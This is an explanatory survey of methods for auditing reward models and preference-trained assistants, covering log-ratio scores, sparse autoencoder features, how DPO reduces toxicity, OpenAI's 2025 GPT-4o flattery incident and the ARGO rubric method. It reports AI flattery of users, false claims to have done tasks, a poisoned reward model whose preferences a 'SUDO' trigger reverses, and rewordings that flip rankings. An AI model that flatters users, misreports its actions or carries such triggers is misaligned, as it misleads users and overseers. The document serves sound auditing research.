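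These experiments are good evidence that reward models inherit values, since models trained on the same labels still differed. The figure of 100,000 pairs is less certain. Christian and colleagues trained small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of all the weights, and heavier training might erase the gap with less data. They also tracked the gap on only one question and two dimensions of value.

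The "love" and "freedom" models that started the inquiry also call for caution. Their developer trained them on more than 630,000 pairs, and a striking gap remained. But the training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve the base model's values, as Christian and colleagues point out. Their own runs used the ordinary loss, so they are the better guide to what an ordinary reward model inherits.

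### The same search on an implicit reward

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they start from should already have them. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the Big Two list. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The closed form for the KL-penalised optimum implies that log(q/p) is an implicit reward up to scale and a constant, where p is a token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. For one-token answers, this search takes much less compute than the search on a reward model, because one pass through each language model gives the probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

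Christian and colleagues' β is the reciprocal of the penalty strength used in the earlier sections. The reward should therefore be the log-ratio divided by β, plus a constant for the prompt. They print the log-ratio multiplied by β, which is correct only if β is the penalty strength itself. If that strength is 0.1, their β is 10, and a log-ratio of 2.08 corresponds to a reward of 0.208, but the printed formula would give 20.8. The error doesn't affect their findings, since the scores they report leave β out.

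A more serious problem is that improbable tokens dominate the raw log-ratios. If the probability of "Freedom" rises from 0.05 in the first model to 0.40 in the second, while that of a code fragment rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the fragment gets the larger log-ratio because its probability increased 1,000-fold and that of "Freedom" only 8-fold.

| | p | q | log(q/p) | ½(p + q) | Weighted score |
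|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.225 | 0.47 |
| Code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The log-ratio ranks the code fragment far higher among the second model's preferences, even though neither model will ever write it in practice. Gemma and Llama share a vocabulary of more than 85,000 tokens, and fragments like this crowd out the words an auditor cares about.

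Christian and colleagues' solution is the last column, the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

MWLR = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

It multiplies each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, so a token scores highly only if at least one model gives it a reasonably high probability. "Freedom" now has the highest score by a wide margin.

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) dealt with the same problem earlier, in text generation. It chooses tokens that a strong model favours more than a weak one does, and some implausible tokens have high log-ratios. To exclude them, it discards any token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely token's. *LoopCD* (2026) applies the same cut-off to a newer type of model. The cut-off leaves the log-ratios of the surviving tokens unchanged, whereas MWLR changes all of them.

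### Testing it on a model trained towards authority

To check that such a score can find a known change, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". After 50 passes through 360 examples, the model answered each of nine questions it hadn't seen in training with one of the ten words. They then compared it with the original model using eight candidate scores and counted how many of the ten words appeared in each score's top ten.

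When the test used the same chat formatting as the training, four scores recovered all ten words: MWLR, a version weighted by q alone, a version that raised very low probabilities to a floor, and one based on a different measure of divergence. The raw log-ratio did not recover all ten. With other formatting, MWLR and the q-weighted version tied for best. The paper's main text states that MWLR outperformed every alternative, but the appendix supports only the claim that it did as well as any.

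Christian and colleagues chose MWLR over the q-weighted score because it is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else. This is useful for comparing Gemma with Llama, since neither is the other's reference model. The test was easy, because anyone could discover that a model answers "obedience" by asking it for the best thing in the world. The result therefore doesn't establish that MWLR can detect a subtle shift that sampling would miss.

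### "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 comparisons

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest MWLR of any token, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only the asterisks for bold text. The contrast between the two reward models reappeared at the extremes of the list even though the method was not set up to look for these words.

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for seven Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The pairings show that the difference isn't limited to two small models, but they aren't 21 independent tests, since each Gemma model appears in seven of them and all use the same question.

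The gap also grew with model size in almost every case. Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is stronger in larger models, but it could also arise because larger models are more confident in their top answer. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the score for "Freedom" was 0.50 with the smallest Gemma, 0.83 with the middle one and 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability is the same in all three comparisons, so the score must have risen because the larger Gemmas give "Freedom" a lower probability. If Llama's probability were 0.4, Gemma's would have fallen from about 0.04 to 0.0006. A larger model that puts nearly all its probability on its top answer would show this pattern even if it ranked the other words in the same order as the smaller model.

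Some high-scoring tokens are also not answers. "That" came second on the Llama side, probably as the start of a sentence. "Friend" came sixth and "Har" seventh, possibly as the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", which would count as communion. A reward model scores a token as a complete reply, but a language model's probability for that token covers every reply that begins with it. The two searches therefore measure slightly different things, even with the same prompt.

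### What the weighted score still measures

MWLR is no longer the reward defined by the KL formula. If a second word, "Curiosity", rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, its log-ratio is 3.00, compared with 2.08 for "Freedom". A KL-penalised method would have needed to give "Curiosity" the higher reward to produce this change. But the MWLR of "Curiosity" is only 0.03, compared with 0.47 for "Freedom". The weighting has reversed the order of two plausible words, and no choice of β can restore the original order.

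Differences between MWLR scores also lose their meaning, because each log-ratio has a different weight and the constant for each prompt no longer cancels. An auditor therefore can't put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to predict how often people would choose one word over another.

Because the weight is always positive, MWLR has the same sign as the raw log-ratio. A positive MWLR means that the second model is more likely than the first to give the token, and a large one means that the difference would be noticeable in use. MWLR therefore measures how two assistants' behaviour differs, which is often what an auditor wants to know. To estimate the reward behind a change, the auditor should use MWLR or a cut-off to choose which tokens to examine, then base the estimate on their raw log-ratios.

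The q-weighted score is useful if the first model is the second one's reference, because the scores of all tokens then sum to the KL penalty for a one-token reply, and each score is that token's contribution to the penalty. But the score is close to zero for words that training has suppressed. If the probability of "Love" falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its q-weighted score is −0.006 and its MWLR is −1.56. Weighting by the mixture is therefore better for an auditor who wants to know what an assistant has stopped saying.

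### Where an inherited value appears

Assistants seem to keep their base models' leanings much as reward models do. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty and kindness, such as when someone asks about a bad cake. They trained eight assistants, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and reinforcement learning). Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the base model appeared to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the method did. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces models through stages of training and finds that supervised fine-tuning generally sets their values, and that later preference training rarely realigns them. However, it also reports that different preference losses can lead to different values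 from the same data.

An explicit reward model and an implicit reward reveal such a leaning differently, because the implicit reward leaves out whatever the reference model already favoured. Suppose a Gemma model favours "Love" over "Freedom" by log-odds of 3 before preference training, and the labellers are evenly split between the two words. DPO then leaves the odds unchanged, so the implicit margin is zero, although the assistant still picks "Love" over "Freedom" 95% of the time.

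An explicit reward model built on the same Gemma model as the assistant could favour "Love" even though the labellers were split. An auditor who attributed that preference to the labellers would be wrong, but would still predict the assistant's answer correctly, because both models were built on Gemma. A reward model built on Llama might have favoured "Freedom" instead, and the auditor would then have been wrong about both the labellers and the assistant.

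This affects Lambert's proposal to understand an assistant's preference pairs by training a reward model on them. With fewer than about 100,000 pairs, the reward model may reflect the auditor's choice of base model as well as the data. Training two reward models from different bases would expose the problem with modest extra compute. If both score the same word highly, the preference is more likely to come from the pairs, though the two bases could share a bias. If only one does, the auditor has little reason to attribute the preference to the labellers.

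## Sparse features inside reward models and directly trained assistants

Scoring a vocabulary shows which words a reward model favours, but not what inside the network produces the scores. An auditor who has the weights can record the network's internal activity as it processes a reply. That activity is hard to interpret directly, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one thing a person can name.

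### From internal activity to a reward

Let h be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one layer and one token. The autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one entry per feature and is many times longer than h. Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

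‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term makes ĥ a close copy of h. The second, with strength λ, pushes most features to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest features. Each feature j has a direction v_j, a column of W_d, and ĥ is the sum of these directions weighted by z_j, plus the constant b_d.

To label a feature, people read the texts on which it is most active, or have a language model read them and write a description. The label is a hypothesis about when the feature is active. Whether the feature affects the reward is a separate question, which an auditor can answer by removing the feature and letting the rest of the network finish its calculation:

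effect of j = r(h) − r(h − z_j v_j)

This takes a separate pass through the network for every feature. A quicker estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes with each number in h:

effect of j ≈ z_j × (v_j · ∇r)

One backward pass gives the gradient, which provides an estimate for every feature at once. The method suits reward models because they have only one output. A language model outputs a probability for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens at every position, so the auditor first has to choose which probabilities to explain.

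The estimate can be poor when the reward levels off. Suppose the reward depends on a feature's activity z through the curve 2z/(1 + z). At z = 3, removing the feature lowers the reward by 1.5. But the slope there is only 0.125, so the gradient estimate is 3 × 0.125, or about 0.38. Averaging the slope over four equal steps between 0 and 3, a method called integrated gradients, raises the estimate to 1.42.

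A feature that adds 2 points to both replies to a prompt has a large effect on each score and none on the margin.

### Web addresses, thanks and "You're right"

In 2024, researchers tried this on a preference model (another name for a reward model). It was built on GPT-J, an open language model with about 6 billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless replies. The researchers trained autoencoders at six layers, with about 32,000 features each. They selected the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest difference in score from about 155,000, used integrated gradients to shortlist 300 features, and then removed those features one at a time.

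Many of the features that mattered were superficial. In one pair, removing a feature that was active on "I don't know" raised the preferred reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected reply's score unchanged. Other features lowered the score for repeated text and for pieces of web addresses.

The researchers then used the features to build high-scoring replies by hand. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score considerably. Removing four features connected with the phrase and its punctuation lowered the score, though in most versions it stayed above that of the plain answer. A reply that conceded a mistake and told the user "You're right" also scored much higher than the correct answer. Removing three features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" cancelled only part of that gain.

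These removals are good evidence that the features affect the score, but the remaining gaps show that they don't fully explain it. Commenters questioned how far the findings apply to other reward models. GPT-J was already an old model, and the HH labels are inconsistent. The preference model's average margin on its own training pairs was only 1.36, which corresponds to an 80% chance of matching the labeller's choice. Odd combinations such as "Thank you. No problem!" may also never occur as replies in the training data, so their high scores could result from the text being unfamiliar rather than from a rule the model applies to ordinary replies.

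Another commenter asked whether the autoencoder was necessary, since a developer can read high-scoring replies, guess that longer ones do better, and test the guess by lengthening a reply. The counter-argument was that such edits change more than intended. For example, cutting a reply short may also delete its final full stop, which has its own effect, and a developer could see this in the features. That is a sensible use for them, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches.

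### Features as the terms of the reward

In the GPT-J experiment, the layers above the autoencoder could combine features in complicated ways. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove those layers. Their reward model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama 3 model, passes the activity at the reply's last token through a sparse autoencoder, and computes

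r(x, y) = Σ w_i z_i

Feature i contributes exactly w_i z_i, so finding its contribution doesn't require removing the feature or computing a gradient. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any reply.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect whole sentences instead of single words. They then froze the encoder and trained the lower layers and the weights w_i on about 80,000 preference pairs. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model built on a Llama of the same original size. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered SARM's score to 68.4. A reward that an auditor can split into separate terms therefore doesn't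 have to be less accurate.

The sum is exact, but the labels used to interpret its terms are imprecise. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. It labelled one positively weighted feature "Ethical considerations", yet one of the three published examples is a routine closing line inviting further questions. An auditor who trusted the label would conclude that the model rewards ethical reasoning, when some of that reward may be for a polite ending.

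Zhang and colleagues also tested one feature by intervention. They chose the feature most associated with safe replies in one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the replies in another benchmark. Safe replies to risky requests scored higher, while the scores of other replies hardly changed. Because the score is a weighted sum, changing w_i must change it wherever feature i is active. The experiment therefore establishes only that this feature is active on safe replies and rarely elsewhere, even in data not used to choose it. They did not test the other labels this way.

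*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse features to build a reward model with few trained parameters. It keeps the language model frozen and selects 256 feature directions, half from features that are active more often on preferred replies and half from features that are active more often on rejected ones. A small network turns the reply's position along these directions into a score. With Gemma 2 9B and about 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models compared on truthfulness, and it trained less than 1% as many parameters. Because SparseRM is a new reward model, it can't be used to explain an existing one. It is also harder to interpret than SARM, because the small network can combine the 256 numbers in ways that no single weight describes.

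### Testing safety features by changing the data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied conventional reward models that they had trained from Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety comparisons. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features. For each one, they added up its activity over all the preferred replies (h⁺) and all the rejected replies (h⁻) and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the 32 rated highest became the safety features. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

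The label of a safety-relevant feature may not show whether the feature is associated with preferred or rejected replies. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as covering content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score of +0.59 means it is at least 3.9 times as active on the preferred replies as on the rejected ones. Presumably it responds to harmful subjects in general, including replies that condemn them. Someone who took the description literally would conclude that the reward model favours harmful content.

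Shi, Xie and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, swapping the labels on those pairs, and training new reward models. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench.

| Labels swapped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5%, chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
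| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5%, chosen by largest reward margin | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Swapping about 500 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score by 9 points but the chat score hardly at all. The features evidently pick out pairs that matter for safety, and do so more selectively than the reward itself. Deleting the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest raised the safety score to 94.2, but this gain is small, since deleting pairs at random moved the score by up to a point.

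This intervention changed the data, not the network's features, so it doesn't establish that the reward model bases its own safety judgements on these 32 features. An auditor could test this by removing the features from the trained network and scoring the same replies again.

### Features that predict a flipped preference

A feature can be an excellent sign that a reward model is about to make a mistake without being the cause. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures both. The experiments start from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and alter them until the ranking flips, although a person should still prefer the same reply. The alterations are of three kinds:

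- GPT-4o rewords the parts of both replies to which the score is most sensitive.
- The better reply gains a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gains a sentence calling itself helpful and safe.
- The word "SUDO" appears in the prompt, which reverses the preferences of a reward model that someone had deliberately trained on poisoned data.

(The added warning is a less convincing example of an unchanged meaning, since a reader might reasonably trust such a reply less.)

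A small classifier then labeled pairs as flipped or original, using the differences in internal activity between the two replies. One version used the raw activity and another used the sparse features, both averaged over the tokens of each reply. The experiments also tested two repairs. One suppressed the features whose activity the alterations had raised most. The other left the network unchanged and added a learned correction, a weighted sum of the features, to the final score. The table gives results on the HH data.

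| Alteration | Flips detected, raw activity | Flips detected, sparse features | Rankings restored by suppression | Rankings restored by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (Skywork reward model, Llama 3.1 8B) | 50.9% | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Added sentences (same model) | 68.9% | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Trigger word (poisoned 7B model) | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

The detection columns give accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

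The raw activity must contain the information that raises the score from 50.9% to 94.6%, because the autoencoder computes its features from that activity. The autoencoder may do better because it transforms each token's activity before averaging can blur the signal. The classifier also compares GPT-4o's rewordings with untouched originals, so it may partly be recognising rewritten text. Rewordings that failed to flip the ranking would make a better comparison than the originals.

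Suppressing features is the stronger test of causation. For the trigger word, it restored 95% of the rankings, so the poisoned preference seems to depend on a small set of features. For rewording, it restored fewer than a third, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 100% to 85.8% and the RewardBench 2 score fell from 87.0 to 81.4. Some of that damage may come from replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. The learned correction worked well on the added sentences and did little harm to other scores. But its weights were trained on altered pairs to correct the rankings, so its success only confirms that the features can be used to detect the added sentences.

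### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

A directly trained assistant has no final score to trace back. An auditor can construct one, such as the log-probability of one reply minus that of another, but that score applies only to those two replies. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) started instead from a known change in behaviour and looked for its cause inside the network.

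Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. Each neuron in its feed-forward layers has input weights, which determine when the neuron is active, and output weights, which it adds to the network's activity when it is. Some neurons' output weights make insults and obscenities more likely. To find these neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's activity to separate toxic from harmless internet comments, then picked the 128 neurons whose output weights pointed most nearly in the classifier's toxic direction.

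They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one steered to be toxic. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the toxic neurons kept the same outputs. These neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the network's activity away from the patterns that trigger them.

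Lee and colleagues confirmed that the capacity for toxic output remained after DPO by multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. This explains why such training can be easy to undo, but it doesn't prove that DPO worked by reducing those neurons' activation, since the same multiplication might well make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

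Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found it incomplete. In each pre-DPO model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average activity after DPO. If lower activity in these neurons were the main mechanism, this change would reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO does. It reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

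Yang, Sondej and colleagues attribute the reduction in toxicity to far more neurons. After DPO, neurons whose outputs point towards toxicity tend to be less active, and neurons whose outputs point away from it tend to be more active. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed to the reduction into four groups, by the direction of their output and whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activity lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 after DPO itself. In Mistral, it lowered the score to 0.138, compared with 0.191 after DPO.

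Those results are less surprising than they look, because the four groups together contain every neuron whose change lowered the measured toxicity (just over half of the network's neurons) and exclude those whose change raised it. Transferring only the helpful changes should reduce toxicity, and could easily reduce it more than transferring all the changes would. Still, the experiment makes a convincing case that the effect is spread across many neurons. That is discouraging for an auditor, because there is no short list of neurons to inspect even when the preference pairs were built to teach one thing, rather than the many things that ordinary preference data teach.

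### Learned feedback patterns

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) asked more generally whether a fine-tuned model's activity can reveal if it has learned the preferences in its training feedback. They defined a learned feedback pattern as a change in a model's activity that comes from fine-tuning and improves its performance on the fine-tuning objective. They trained small models, with up to about 2 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to reward some for positive film reviews, and DPO to train others on the HH data or on pairs in which the toxic reply was preferred.

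For each model, Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most. They then wrote sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activity for the first and last was from the activity for the neutral one. If the distances were 3 and 4, a second model, called a probe, would learn to output +3 for "great" and −4 for "awful". After rescaling, they compared the probe's outputs with the rewards used in training. For the models trained with DPO, the probe only had to classify each text as positive or negative.

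The plus and minus signs in this procedure come from the researchers' texts, not from the network. A probe on a DPO-trained model may therefore succeed because the network represents toxic and polite text differently, as it might have before any preference training. Running the same probe on the original model would show how much of the pattern is new.

The features' labels can also mislead. In an earlier LessWrong post, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues compared 50 features from a small model trained to write positive film reviews with 50 from its base model. GPT-4's labels mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 features in the fine-tuned model and 13 in the base model. The researchers thought it very unlikely that a general language model would devote 13 of 50 features to opinions about films, and suspected that the sample of texts had skewed the labels. The texts given to GPT-4 were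 all film reviews, so a feature for negative language in general would have looked like one for negative reviews.

### Looking for flattery with each method

In the earlier example of the summary about prices, the explicit reward model gives the flattering reply 2.0 and the correction 0.5. The auditor finds a feature that is active on "You're right" and removes it from the model's activations on both replies. The flattering reply drops to 1.1 and the correction stays at 0.5, so the feature accounts for 0.9 of the original 1.5 margin on this pair. Removing it lowers the predicted share of people choosing the flattering reply from 82% to 65%.

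That is not yet evidence of a preference for flattery, because "You're right" is sometimes the correct answer. The auditor should repeat the test on new prompts in which half the users are mistaken and half are correct. If the feature raises the score equally in both cases, the model rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. If it raises the score mainly when the user is mistaken, it is closer to flattery in the strict sense. Either finding would be worrying, but they call for different repairs to the data.

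The remaining margin of 0.6 could come from other features or from activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Two features may also have the same effect, so that removing either one barely changes the margin but removing both changes it a lot. A search that tests features only one at a time would miss them.

With a DPO-trained assistant, the auditor has to measure the feature's effect in both the assistant and the reference model. In the earlier example, the log-probability margin of flattery over correction was −4 in the reference model and −0.5 after some DPO training. Suppose that removing the agreement feature lowers the assistant's margin from −0.5 to −3, and the reference model's from −4 to −5. The feature contributes 2.5 in the assistant, but it already contributed 1 before preference training, so DPO added 1.5 through this feature. When β is 0.1, the implicit reward margin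 is 0.35, and the feature accounts for 0.15 of it. An auditor who measured only the assistant would attribute the full 2.5 to the preference pairs.

This comparison requires features that mean the same thing in both networks, which is often realistic after light training. For example, Liu and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the pretrained Gemma 2 2B to interpret its instruction-tuned version. The auditor can check this requirement by measuring how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs each network's activations.

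A change in the margin also isn't enough to confirm the result in an assistant, because the margin covers only the two replies the auditor wrote. The auditor should remove the feature, sample new replies to prompts that contain mistakes, and count how many still flatter the user. If the rate barely falls, the feature may have affected one phrase rather than the habit. Training may also have spread the habit over so many neurons that no single feature has much effect, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues found for toxicity. DPO may therefore have encouraged flattery even if the auditor finds no important flattery feature in a directly trained assistant.

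Finding a flattery feature in an assistant doesn't prove that the assistant flatters people. In GPT-2, DPO left the neurons that produced toxic text almost unchanged, although the model used them much less. A flattery feature could likewise remain in an assistant that has learned to correct its users, and a small later change to the weights might bring the flattery back.

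## OpenAI's reward models and the rubrics extracted from them

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the assistant flatter its users. Four days later, the company started restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the assistant also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The incident is a good test of the case for explicit rewards, because OpenAI had separate reward signals to inspect and still released the update.

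### The rewards behind the update

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. These include whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the shift larger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, said the cause was too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are consistent, because a click records a user's immediate reaction to a reply, not whether the advice later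 proves sound.

Some invented numbers show how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1.0 below a correcting one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total margin for flattery is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the margin is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so training encourages it. An auditor who tested each signal separately would get the same margins in both cases and would have to compute the weighted total to find the problem.

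Having separate signals helped OpenAI diagnose the problem because it had a specific component to suspect. In DPO, the clicks would have been mixed in with all the other preference pairs, and developers would have had to train again without them to isolate their effect. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI didn't publish the scores its signals gave to flattering replies, or results from an assistant trained without the thumbs signal.

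### Why the checks passed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts try the model, tests its safety, and compares it with the current version in an A/B test with a small number of users. The checks OpenAI describes all examine the assistant's replies or people's reactions to them, and none uses the reward signals to score flattering and candid replies.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require a sycophancy evaluation before release. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

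The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just added to the reward. An assistant trained to get more thumbs-ups should get them whether its replies have become more useful or only more agreeable. The new signal could have had excellent predictive accuracy without protecting against this fault.

OpenAI noticed the problem only after release. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had expected. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began the full rollback.

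An audit of the combined reward might have caught the shift earlier. An auditor could have written a few hundred pairs of flattering and correcting replies and compared their reward margins under the old and new weights. This would have taken little computing, but the auditor would have had to suspect flattery already.

### How ARGO writes a rubric

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method developed at OpenAI that starts without a suspected fault. ARGO turns a reward model into a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging replies. If a judge who follows the rubric makes the same choices as the reward model, the rubric is a candidate description of what the reward model scores highly.

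ARGO uses two language models besides the reward model. One writes rubrics, and the other is a reasoning model that judges replies. The judge never changes during training. ARGO repeats four steps:

1. The rubric writer produces a batch of candidates, each with criteria, descriptions and usually a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to many pairs of replies, and a program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
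3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rubric writer so that it becomes more likely to produce rubrics that match well.
4. The program reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

The measure in the second step is a KL divergence. If p is the reward model's probability that the first reply is better, and q is the judge's, the divergence for that pair is

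KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal. ARGO searches for the rubric with the lowest average divergence over all the pairs. This divergence compares two predictions of a choice, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF compares two assistants, so β doesn't appear.

In the earlier example about prices, p is 0.82 for the flattering reply. The table shows four possible rubrics with invented judge's probabilities.

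| Main instruction in the rubric | Judge's probability for the flattering reply | KL | Same choice as the reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put factual accuracy first | 0.30 | 0.58 | No |
| Give accuracy and warmth equal weight | 0.49 | 0.23 | No |
| Favour replies that accept the user's premise | 0.75 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Always choose the reply that agrees with the user | 0.99 | 0.37 | Yes |

The third rubric is the best match. The fourth leads to the same choice but makes the judge far too certain, so it has a higher divergence than the second rubric, which leads to the opposite choice. A rubric can therefore do well on accuracy, which counts only matching choices, and badly on the KL objective. Sodhi and colleagues minimise the divergence but report accuracy, so their results don't show how well the rubrics capture the strength of the reward model's preferences.

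### Two groups of users and a web page with broken buttons

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models. The labellers for one, Population A, resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while those for the other, Population B, were experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. For both reward models, the rubrics' accuracy on held-out pairs improved during training.

| | Population A | Population B |
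|---|---|---|
| First criteria listed | Relevance, concrete deliverables, proactive help | Exactly what the user asked for with few extras, factual integrity, following constraints |
| Favours | Accepting the user's premise, a confident and affirming tone, targeted fixes | Direct answers, short refusals, one clarifying question when necessary |
| Penalises | Caution when the user has invited a guess, abstract explanations | Invented details, menus of options, false claims to have done something, such as sending an email |

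Population A's rubric puts accuracy fourth of eight criteria. It describes concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and steps, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues worry that an assistant trained on this reward would confidently produce whatever people ask for but make more errors that only a careful reader would find. They also call the reward mildly sycophantic and compare the risk with the GPT-4o incident, but they don't say that OpenAI used Population A's reward model in that GPT-4o update.

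An auditor can treat the phrase about minor inaccuracies as a hypothesis and test it directly on the reward model. The auditor could add one small error to a reply with working code, then compare its score with the score of an accurate reply that only explains the idea. Repeating this with larger errors would show how much inaccuracy the reward model tolerates, which the rubric leaves vague.

The two populations saw different prompts and replies, so their rubrics reflect the material as well as the people, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. If Population A asked for code more often, its rubric might emphasise deliverables for that reason alone. Running both reward models on the same pairs would give a fairer comparison, though it wouldn't remove differences that came from their training prompts.

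A third reward model judged web pages with the same content but different designs. People had compared the pages by appearance. ARGO's rubric gave the most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. In the published example, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

This is only one example, and the reward model may have learned exactly what its labellers were asked to judge. People comparing the look of two pages have little reason to click the buttons. This becomes a risk when a developer uses such a model as the only reward in training another model to build websites. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for functionality.

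### What 76% and 64% measure

ARGO can also learn a rubric directly from the labellers' choices, without a reward model. On Population A, Sodhi and colleagues found that rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out data, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the labellers' choices. They suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, which gives the rubric writer a cleaner target.

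That explanation makes sense. Suppose 82% of people would choose the flattering reply over the correction, but each pair has only one label. If a judge gives the flattering reply a probability of 0.75, its divergence from the label is 0.29 when the labeller chose flattery and 1.39 when the labeller chose the correction. Its divergence from the reward model's probability of 0.82 is 0.01 every time, so the rubric writer gets more consistent feedback from the same number of pairs.

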